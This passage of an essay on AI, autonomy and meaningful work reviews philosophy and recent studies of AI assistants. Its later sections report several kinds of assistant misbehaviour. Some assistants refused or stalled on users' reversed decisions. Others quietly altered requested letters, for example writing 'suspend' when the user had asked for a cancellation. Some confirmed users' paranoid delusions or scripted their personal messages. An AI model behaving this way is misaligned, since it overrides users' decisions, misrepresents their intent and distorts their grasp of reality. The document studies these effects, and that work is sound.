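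Koralus mentions research suggesting that no evidence that nudges work remains after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. He uses it to question whether nudges are everywhere, but it also weakens his warning, because nudges can hardly threaten anyone's autonomy if they have little effect. He could reply that a system that knows a person well and advises her all day would influence her far more than a form from her employer, but he does not measure this in his paper.

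Koralus instead proposes an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a topic without trying to persuade her of a particular answer. If a student thinks knowledge is justified true belief, the tutor asks about someone who correctly believes it is noon because a stopped clock happens to show twelve. Most students conclude that this person does not know the time, and give up the definition. Although the tutor raised the question, Koralus holds that the new view is the student's own, because she changed her mind by her own standards.

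He calls the aim erotetic equilibrium, after the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of questions. She does not have to go through them all, since doing so would leave her unable to decide anything. Someone in a hurry who orders fish from a good restaurant nearby may have made a choice she would stand by on reflection. But if the delivery app shows her a large sign for today's most popular dish, she may order that for fear of missing out, a reason she would reject if she thought about it.

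Koralus concedes that questions can be used to manipulate people too. "The sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", he writes, so a system must seek the truth and try to help the user find her own stable view. This is the weakest point of the proposal, because the user cannot easily check what a system is trying to do. Even an honest tutor's opinions affect which questions she asks. A system that kept asking the teacher whether she was tired of marking, and never asked whom she would miss if she left, could lead her to quit teaching without recommending anything.

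He tries to limit this danger by requiring that users own and control their systems, that their deliberations stay private, and that they can choose among sets of questions developed by different communities. Mill had a similar worry about owners of gambling houses, who make their living by encouraging others to gamble. He saw considerable force in the argument for protecting people's choices from persuaders who stand to profit, though he would not say whether it justified punishing the owners. By the same reasoning, a company that profits from users' answers would be a poor choice to write the system's questions.

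Questioning is also unsuitable for many decisions. A patient in severe pain wants the right dose, and discussing her reasons would delay it. Koralus's method is most useful where the independence condition matters, as with a marriage or a career, because it can reduce the accuracy a person loses by deciding for herself. If good questions raised her accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, she would lose only five percentage points by not following the system, and *D* would need to exceed only 0.05*G*. Koralus has not tested whether questions can improve accuracy in this way, and a tired teacher might still prefer to hear the answer. The system could first ask her about the pupils and the textbook, then give its view if she still wanted it.

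## What is left to do when machines can do everything

The teacher could make all the important decisions herself and still find that nobody needs her to carry them out. Suppose she gives up her examination classes because she wants to write a good textbook. A system could produce a better one overnight, and another could teach her old classes without losing patience. She would be free of pain and have as much say over her life as before, but she might wonder what her work was for.

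Someone who thinks that only feelings matter could reply that if the teacher misses the satisfaction of her work, a machine can supply that too.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain to make her think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her head, but would not know it. She could choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need her outside. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life.

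Nozick thought people would refuse, for three reasons. First, they want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. People normally want the feeling of having saved a child because they want to save one. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he held that someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or any other sort of person. Third, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

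Nozick's experience machine is an argument against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. In 1989 he returned to the argument with a more ordinary example: few parents would wish their child a happy life that depended on deceptions she never detected, such as friends who secretly laughed at her paintings and a husband who had affairs. He asked only whether the machine offers the best life, not whether it is better than a life of torture, and he did not object to using it in limited doses. His argument therefore gives no reason to deny someone in agony an afternoon in the machine.

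### Surveys about plugging in

For decades most philosophers considered the experience machine argument decisive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they became less confident once researchers began surveying people about it.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people refuse the experience machine out of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. They may be attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. To test this, he reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to the door and tells the person who answers that she has been living in an experience machine by mistake and can stay or return to her real life. De Brigard told some students nothing about that life, others that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security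 jail, and a third group that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

This reversal makes the machine the status quo, so the bias remains but now favors the machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tried to remove the bias by asking students what would be best for a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reused the story but made Boris equally happy in either life. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) offered people a single-user machine, and told a second group that their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own.

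| Survey | The choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an undescribed life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, much happier in the machine | about 80 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in either | 81 | 90% |
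| Weijers, 2018 | Enter a machine for one | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's results suggest that attachment to a familiar life explains part of the refusal, since half the students turned down a real fortune to stay where they were. But attachment alone would have kept nearly all of the 24 who knew nothing about the life outside, and 13 of them wanted to leave. With groups this small, a few different answers would change these conclusions.

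In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers called status quo bias the best explanation of why people refuse the machine. It has a smaller role in his later figures. The share of people choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher with the story of Boris than with Nozick's wording. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 12 to making neither life the status quo. Irrelevant factors matter because many people reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine will break down.

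Rowland's explanation is that people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality for enough pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers his survey badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people for their reasons, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so someone almost certain that only pleasure matters might still choose it in case reality matters too. The survey therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

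In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29 per cent of people would enter a machine that made the rest of their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable, but 53 per cent would take a daily pill with the same effect. Only 26 per cent would enter a machine to avoid a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences, so the machine seems to put people off even as an escape from suffering.

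The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the pill as a different test from the tank. Someone who takes the pill still sees her friends and does her job, and gives up only the feelings that would fit what happens to her. Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. That pill is even less like the tank, because it could help her do things instead of making her feel that she had done them.

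In Weijers's last survey, refusals fell by almost half once family and friends had gone, which suggests that much of what people value in reality is the company of those they love. This result comes from conference slides, and some people may simply have followed their family's example. Still, it fits earlier surveys, where people often mentioned a husband, a son or a girlfriend they could not leave.

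None of these surveys isolates Nozick's first reason, that people want to do things, because people might also choose reality to know the truth or stay with their children. The result machine, from the same essay, separates these reasons better. It produces in the world whatever its user would have produced. If she would have written a novel, the novel exists and people read it, but she did not write it. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. Powerful automation would be much more like the result machine than the experience machine, because the textbook and the cured patients would be real.

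### What counts as an achievement

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford explains what the user of a result machine lacks. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its product. A process is difficult if it takes enough intense effort, so a short walk can be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke but not for her nurse. A person causes a result competently if she understands well enough how her actions bring it about. A thief who opens a safe by spinning the dial at random all night may have worked hard, but he succeeded by luck, so opening it was not an achievement.

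Bradford thinks much of the value of an achievement comes from exercising one's will and reason, and she does not require the product to be valuable. This explains why climbing a mountain can be worth doing even though it produces nothing anyone needs. It also seems to imply that a man who digs his garden with a spoon achieves more than one who uses a spade. Bradford can accept this and still think the man with the spoon is foolish, since he could have spent the effort on something both difficult and useful.

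In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that achievement is a key part of meaningful work and that automation creates gaps in it. An achievement gap appears when work produces something good but nobody has contributed enough to take credit for it. It is the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame.

In an interview with Tubali, in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*, Sven Nyholm discusses the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. An employee of Google DeepMind sat at the board and placed AlphaGo's stones, but nobody thought that he had become the champion. Nyholm suggests that the employee need not have been a skilled player or even have known all the rules. In fact, the man, Aja Huang, was a strong amateur who had helped build AlphaGo. He could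 share the credit for the program, but his skill at Go contributed nothing to the moves he made.

In 2023 the photographer Boris Eldagsen won a prize in a Sony photography competition with an image of two women, then declined it and revealed that he had made the image with generative AI. He said that people who work this way deserve no credit as photographers, and suggested calling them "promptographers".

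Both cases also suggest the reply that credit can move to someone else instead of disappearing. AlphaGo's engineers achieved a great deal, and writing prompts may become a skill of its own. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter objects that Danaher and Nyholm's claim is ambiguous. It could mean that automation may produce what look like achievement gaps, or that it may leave people with fewer chances of achievement overall. The second claim is much harder to establish, because it requires counting the new opportunities as well as the lost ones. A biologist who no longer counts cells by hand can spend her time designing experiments. But this reply weakens as machines improve, because a machine might design the experiments better too.

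### A proof found twice

Suppose a machine finds the first proof of a theorem that mathematicians have wanted for a century. A mathematician spends a year checking the proof and confirms it is correct. Meanwhile, a student who knows the theorem is true but has never seen the machine's proof works alone for two years and finds a proof.

The machine's proof is the most useful to mathematics, since others can now build on the theorem. But Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort, and a machine that uses a lot of electricity may still make no effort. If it doesn't, the proof is nobody's achievement, although the engineers can take credit for building the machine.

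The mathematician worked hard and competently to check the proof, and giving people good reason to trust it is a different achievement from finding it. She might also have checked every line without understanding why the approach works, and so missed much of what she hoped to learn. A proof-checking program could take over her part of the work too.

The student meets both of Bradford's conditions. Her work was as difficult as it would have been if nobody had ever proved the theorem, and she understood it just as well. A journal might not publish her result, because she hasn't added to what people know. So people can still achieve things when a machine can do everything, provided they sometimes decline its help, but their achievements may no longer be useful to others.

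The student could have read the machine's proof in an afternoon, but her effort was still real, just as a walker really climbs a mountain that has a road to the summit. Whether the effort made sense depends on what she wanted. If engineers needed the theorem to make a bridge safer, making them wait two years would have been vain. If she wanted only to understand the theorem, reading the proof and working through some exercises might have been enough. Spending two years on it makes the most sense if she wanted to find a proof herself.

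### Freely chosen obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because without them she could not play golf. The book's hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who refuses to work and defends a life of play. He imagines a utopia where machines satisfy every need immediately, and concludes that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. Someone who built a house by hand would be playing a kind of game, as would the student with her theorem, because both could have had the result without the work.

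Suits also described what might go wrong. In the grasshopper's last vision, many people cannot bear to learn that they are only playing, because they think a purpose somebody invents to fill time is not a real one. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that scientists need to solve the old problems again, and eventually they outlaw the machines.

A woman doing a crossword would be annoyed if a stranger filled in the answers, because she wanted to solve it herself. But a nurse should be delighted if a new drug cured all her patients overnight. If she felt cheated, she would have cared more about nursing than about her patients. Many people find their main purpose in work that relieves suffering, and they should hope that work becomes unnecessary. Games could then replace only part of that purpose, because part of the point of nursing was that patients would have been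 worse off without the nurse.

Games can still offer a real purpose. A man who has loved chess for forty years may care about it more than he ever cared about his job. A newly retired man who picks chess from a list because he dreads empty days is filling time, at least at first. Chess becomes a real purpose for him if he comes to care about it for its own sake, as many people do with things they took up for poor reasons.

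John Danaher develops Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that much paid work is bad for people, so they should welcome losing it. They could try to stay useful by merging with machines, which he calls the cyborg utopia. He prefers a virtual utopia, in which people stop competing with machines and devote themselves to games and other activities with limited stakes. A chess club would count, even without a computer. Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, the players make real choices, improve at what they do, meet other people and know that they are playing. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) gives a present-day parallel in Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment.

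The main difficulty for Danaher's utopia is political. Somebody has to decide who gets housing, which medicines to make and what the machines may do. If people left these decisions to a company or a system so they could play, they would live under a power they could not check, however much they enjoyed themselves. Danaher could answer that they should keep governing themselves and play the rest of the time. This is sensible, but then at least one serious task would remain, and people would have to stay good at it.

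### A world with its problems solved

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world that has solved its practical problems and distinguishes two ways people could become redundant there. In shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work better than people can, but people still have plenty to do for themselves, such as keeping fit, learning the piano, or bringing up children. In deep redundancy, even activities like these lose their practical point. A drug keeps the body fit without exercise, a change to the brain gives someone the ability to play the piano without practice, and a system chooses a sofa that the buyer likes better than any she would have found herself.

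Shallow redundancy may be quite easy to bear if everyone has enough money, since pensioners and people with inherited wealth already live without paid work, and many of them live well. Deep redundancy is harder to imagine. Someone who goes for a run could no longer say she was doing it for her heart, and would need another reason to go.

Bostrom thinks that a good deal of value would survive. Life could be extremely pleasant, and he gives this more weight than many philosophers do. Experience could also be richer, with more appreciation of beauty and truth. People could do things for their own sake, as Borgmann hoped they would with focal practices, and could set themselves artificial purposes, as in games. They would also remain part of a culture, with traditions to keep up and other people to please. For example, if a woman's friend wants her to learn a song and sing it at his wedding,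 a recording won't satisfy him, so she has a reason to practise.

If Brady is right that courage and compassion need some suffering, people in a solved world would still have less opportunity to develop them. A more serious objection is that technology this powerful could also give people the enthusiasm to pursue the artificial purposes. A man bored with everything could have his brain adjusted so that he cared passionately about collecting stamps. His passion would be no better evidence that his life was going well than the teacher's contentment is under the last of the five arrangements.

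Bostrom could reply that people didn't choose the interests evolution gave them either. This reply works against the view that only unplanned desires are a person's own. But a man who chose a new interest after careful thought, and could later drop it, would have much more control over his life than one whose interest came with the treatment for his boredom. People in a solved world would therefore need to be able to stay bored long enough to decide what to do about it.

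### Purposes that need a particular person

When someone wants a particular person to do something, a machine cannot take over that person's purpose merely by doing the task better. A man who asks a friend to sing at his wedding wants that friend to sing, even if better singers are available. Someone in hospital who hopes her brother will visit may not be satisfied with a more entertaining visitor. A teacher has a purpose of this kind if a former pupil sends her his first novel and is anxious to hear her opinion.

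People's attachments can change, however. Suppose a machine could feed, comfort and teach a small child better than her parents can. If they insisted on doing everything themselves, they might be putting their wish to be needed before her good, but if they handed everything over, she might come to prefer the machine. Her parents would then lose even the purpose that had seemed safest.

The parents could reasonably hand over some tasks, such as sterilising bottles. But a child becomes attached to her parents largely because they feed her, comfort her and play with her, so if they gave up all of this, the attachment would have little basis. Loving them and being loved by them is plausibly part of what is good for her. They therefore have a reason to keep reading her bedtime stories even if the machine reads better, though not to refuse its help when she is dangerously ill. Friendships also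 grow through favours that a machine could do more efficiently, such as helping someone move house.

Being needed is not a good in itself. A father who kept his son from learning to cook, so that the boy would always come home for dinner, would harm him. Friendship and parenthood can give people a purpose without this kind of dependence, because a grown son who can cook for himself may still want to eat with his father.

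### What people should keep doing themselves

In Tubali's interview, Nyholm says that AI makes people's lives more meaningful if it takes over the tasks they find meaningless and leaves them the others, and less meaningful if it takes over the meaningful ones. He sees the second happening among his students in Munich, many of whom read AI summaries instead of demanding texts, and he asks why anyone would study philosophy without wanting to think.

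In a 2026 essay for Social Europe, the economist Dani Rodrik recalls hoping for a similar division of labour, in which people would do the imagining and machines would carry out the work. He tested this by asking a chatbot to advise the US president on a shortage of home carers. It wrote a detailed memo, with costs and a political strategy he had not asked for. When he told it to disregard political realities, it suggested drafting young people into a National Care Corps and turning empty offices and malls into care districts. Then it rewrote one of his manuscripts as a comedy routine, and he could not stop laughing. These are one person's impressions, not a measurement, but they make it hard to assume that imaginative work will always be left to people.

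Like a group of mathematicians who signed a joint letter about AI, Rodrik fears that people who let machines do their work will lose "conceptual understanding and insight". He compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which help at first and do harm later, and argues that people should limit their use of it. He thinks the worst mistake would be to cede too much to AI, but he does not go as far as the people Suits's grasshopper foresaw, who outlaw machines to protect their own purposes.

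Rodrik's comparison with drugs suits students well, since a student who submits a machine's essay has missed the point of writing one, much as a cyclist who wins by doping has missed much of the point of racing. It suits the carers' memo less well, because disabled people who have been left without help need a policy that works and have no reason to mind whether an economist thought of it. Rodrik could answer that economists who stop thinking about policy will not notice when a memo is wrong. That is a good reason for some economists to keep in practice, but they can do so without ignoring a better plan.

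Nyholm's rule has a similar gap, because the person who finds a task meaningful may not be the person who needs it done. A surgeon may love operating, but if a machine would save more of her patients, the machine should operate. When the result matters mainly to the person doing the work, as with the student's theorem, she has little reason to give the work to a machine unless she wants to. A medical student's essay is harder to classify, because no one else needs the finished essay, but her future patients may need her to have learned from writing it.

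## What AI assistants do to their users' agency

A medical student who has a machine write her essays may become a worse doctor. People who take their quarrels, worries and decisions to an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary language, may likewise become less able to handle them on their own. We need evidence to know how large these effects are. Some researchers have studied conversations with assistants. Others have tested how assistants respond to set questions, how well doctors work once they switch the AI off, or whether users feel more capable. These measures can give different results, because someone may feel more capable while losing a skill.

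### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the site is poor scrubland even though endangered species live there. It might instead lead her, without her noticing, to put economic growth above a forest she cares about. Or she might know the facts, want to save the forest, and ask the assistant to write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment does not express her position, her action does not reflect her values, even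 though her beliefs and judgement are sound.

This definition is closer to autonomy than to agency. It does not count every lost skill or act of deference as a harm. A sailor who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by this standard. The definition also leaves out a person's range of options. A prisoner who understands her position and acts on her own values counts as empowered, though Raz would say she has too few options for an autonomous life. The definition therefore does not cover gradual disempowerment, in which people's options for influencing society shrink.

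Transcripts rarely show what somebody's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls which drugs the patient can get and much of what she understands about her illness, and so could disempower her, but a good doctor uses this power in her interest. Pettit would say that the power already makes her less free if nobody can check it, whereas Sharma and colleagues treat the potential only as a risk.

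They counted disempowerment as actual when the conversation itself contained signs of it. For example, a user might return to say that she regretted sending a message the assistant had written, or that she had acted on a false belief it had encouraged.

### What the conversations contained

The conversations took place over one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that lets researchers study summaries of conversations without reading the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, confirming a delusion counted as severe reality distortion potential, while failing to correct a minor factual mistake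 counted as mild.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer. Actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048 per cent and actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent, which would be roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. The model screened conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for actual distortion, so these figures do not mean that most of the severe cases led to it.

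Rates varied widely between kinds of use, so an average over all conversations is a poor guide to any one of them. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the traffic, and under 1 per cent of those conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The share was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent in those about health or society. Even rare problems would affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

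In the worst cases, the assistant told users they were right that gangs or intelligence services were watching them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Elsewhere it called a user's partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing one side of a quarrel. Some users asked what to write at every stage of a romance, and the assistant wrote the messages and told them to wait three or four hours before sending them. People who regretted sending such messages said things like "it wasn't me", according to the model's summaries, which paraphrase users.

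Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and hardly ever objected to a moral judgement once they had it. The most common cause of reality distortion potential was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, and the assistant rarely invented things outright. A person can therefore lose touch with reality partly because a system agrees with everything she says. Conversations with vulnerable users, and with users who treated the assistant as an authority, more often had disempowerment potential.

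### How far to trust the rates

A model made the ratings, and with events this rare, even a small error rate can matter. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 50 false alarms per 100,000 conversations, while the reported rate of severe reality distortion potential is only 76 per 100,000. Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95 per cent were within one level, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. They warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

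The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because the method examines each transcript separately. A woman who breaks off her engagement on the assistant's advice and regrets it a month later may never tell the assistant. The method is weakest for value judgements, where it detected no actual distortion in the main sample. Someone who has fully adopted the assistant's values will feel no regret, so a search for regret would miss them. Frankfurt's account of autonomy has the same difficulty with the teacher whose mood the system adjusts.

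Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which also supplied the conversations and the models that rated them. The findings are unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe them, but outsiders cannot check them against the private conversations. Users of other assistants may also behave differently. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own products.

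### Why users approved

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Those with signs of actual reality distortion also scored above average, probably because people who have come to believe something false do not know it. Conversations with actual action or value judgement distortion scored well below average, partly because regret was one of the signs used to place a conversation in this group.

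The ratings don't establish that users like being disempowered. Someone who gets a well-written message to send to a difficult brother has reason to be pleased, and the conversation may never harm her. She might also have liked a different answer just as much, which the ratings can't show. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may have a robust desire to defer, as Florman thought many workers do. Still, the ratings show that a thumbs-up is poor evidence that a conversation left the user in charge.

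This matters because companies have used such approval to train assistants. They build a preference model, which learns to predict which of several answers people would choose, and train the assistant to produce answers the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones, so this preference model did little to encourage or discourage them.

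In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The rise coincided with new versions of Claude, but it was gradual, and the kind of people who leave feedback may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

### Testing how assistants respond

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same requests to test six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each kind, a model wrote thousands of imaginary requests, and software selected 500 of them. Another model scored every answer, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result without being told the answer. An assistant that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment received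 ten points, while one that explained the answer received none.

| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask when a request lacks crucial information | 24% |
| Respect the user's values, even odd ones | 42% |
| Correct a false statement in the user's message | 40% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39% |
| Help the user learn instead of giving the answer | 34% |
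| Decline to become the user's partner, friend or professional adviser | 33% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall. They averaged 60 per cent on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 43 for Google, 30 for Meta, 26 for OpenAI and 18 for xAI. But they came last on respecting users' values, with 25 per cent, while Meta's models scored 56. In those tests an imaginary user cared strongly about something strange, such as palindromes, and had to give up money or another ordinary benefit for it. An assistant lost points if it steered her towards the ordinary benefit.

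People who value autonomy could dispute that scoring. A friend who asks "Are you sure?" may be helping someone decide, and an assistant that helps her give up a well-paid job for a palindrome may be helping her make a mistake. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their choices are debatable and say that developers should not try to maximise the scores. The 468 people who rated a selection of the answers agreed only weakly with one another. The average rater scored 0.32 against the others, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring model agreed more closely with the average human rating, at 0.58.

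The newest models in the published results, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, are from 2025. Later models may behave quite differently, since scores changed sharply even between generations from the same company. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on keeping social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. The newest models were also much better than most of their predecessors at asking for missing information. The benchmark measures only an assistant's first reply, so it does not test whether a student who receives guiding questions learns more, or whether she gives up and asks another assistant for the answer.

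### When an assistant changes the decision

An assistant that questions its user can also go too far. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026) studied what happens when users change their minds after a long conversation. In one scenario, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing his decision to remove an employee called Alex. He then asked for a text that went against the conversation so far, either a letter offering Alex his job back or an announcement ruling out his return. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the text in only 4 of 45 trials, usually because it asked him to explain or reconsider first. GPT-5.5 produced it every time. When five of the six models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they always complied.

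Even when an assistant complied, the user did not always get what he had asked for. Of the 44 texts DeepSeek V4-Pro delivered, 29 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly added apologies or self-blame. In another scenario, a founder decided to keep his company private and asked for an email telling the board. Across six models and 90 trials, only nine emails stated this decision plainly. Many of the others announced a pause in the plan to sell shares to the public, which was not what he had decided.

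Wei Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people in the United States. Each played an investor with $10,000 in a small company and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. When the main backer pulled out, everyone chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies followed a script that depended on the participant's randomly assigned group. It gave 60 participants a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and 45 of them sent it.

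Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they still meant to cancel. The other 34 may have read the letter and preferred it, or adjusted their intentions to match what they had just sent. In other groups, the assistant resisted openly, for example by arguing for waiting. People in these groups were less likely to send a letter, but the letters they did send matched their decision. An assistant that argues may therefore be more annoying but less dangerous than one that quietly writes something else.

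More participants would probably have read the letter closely if $10,000 had really been at stake. But the experiment still shows why Collopy's distinction between deciding and carrying out gives limited protection. A person can make all the decisions herself and still lose control of what happens if she does not check how the assistant carries them out. Sharma and colleagues would often have had no sign of this in transcripts, because a user who never notices the change has nothing to regret.

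### Skill after the AI is gone

The best-known evidence that AI can cause deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse, comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. This matters because a missed adenoma can lead to a patient's death. But the study did not assign the examinations at random, and the two three-month periods may have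 differed in season or patients.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Most of the apparent gain that remained after they stopped using the AI disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The less experienced doctors seem to have done better while using the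 AI but learned little from it.

The trial does not rule out deskilling. Its results make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely among the experienced doctors, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. Less experienced doctors normally improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether this kind of AI weakens doctors' skill, and suggest that the effect may depend on how doctors use it.

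Evidence from other activities points more towards loss. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite a controlled experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with an AI remembered less of what they had written, and continued to do worse when they had to write without it. They also cite a study in which drivers who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way, and the same pattern held three years later. Margondai and colleagues call this evidence "convergent rather than conclusive", because several of the studies are preprints or can show only a correlation.

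Such worries go back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. People who could write did not lose the ability to think, but Margondai and colleagues reply that writing took over only memory and the calculator only arithmetic, whereas AI can take over judgement, which those tools left to people. They add that companies often design AI to keep people using it, and that it may adapt to each user. These differences make the comparison with writing less reassuring, but they do not show that judgement fades as a sense of direction does.

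They also accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. A few slow months may not matter much to a writer who wants to draft her own essays again. But a surgeon whose system fails during an operation has no time to relearn anything. Under the tests for harmful dependence, a doctor losing the ability to spot growths also matters because she may not notice when the AI misses one.

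### People who feel more capable

Many regular users say that AI has given them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore, using video diaries and interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Most participants reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their lives.

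Some gains in agency were small, such as fixing a door after a chatbot identified the broken part from a photograph. Others were substantial. Koh, in Singapore, knew nothing about support for his autistic son, and used AI to learn enough to judge whether the clinicians were any good. "I no longer feel that I'm out of control," he said. He still dealt with the clinicians himself but understood them better, so he gained agency without handing over any decisions.

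The study did not focus on disabled users, who may have even more to gain. Suppose a man whose hands shake too badly to type dictates a complaint to his landlord, has an assistant organize it, and checks it before he sends it. He can do something he could not do before, and he still decides what the letter says. A researcher who measured only how much he relied on the assistant would miss this, just as the professionals who made Zola climb stairs overlooked what he wanted to do with his day.

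But Beacock and colleagues measured only how capable people felt, not how capable they were, and they say that some of the gains may be illusory. A business owner they call Rhonda asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she believed it had raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, in which sustained use of AI brought no discernible lasting benefit to people's well-being. Well-being is not the same as agency, but someone who had really gained as much as Rhonda describes would probably be happier too.

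One participant caught himself turning to a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Few participants felt any more able to influence employers, governments or the technology itself. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the study, and the participants were already keen users of AI.

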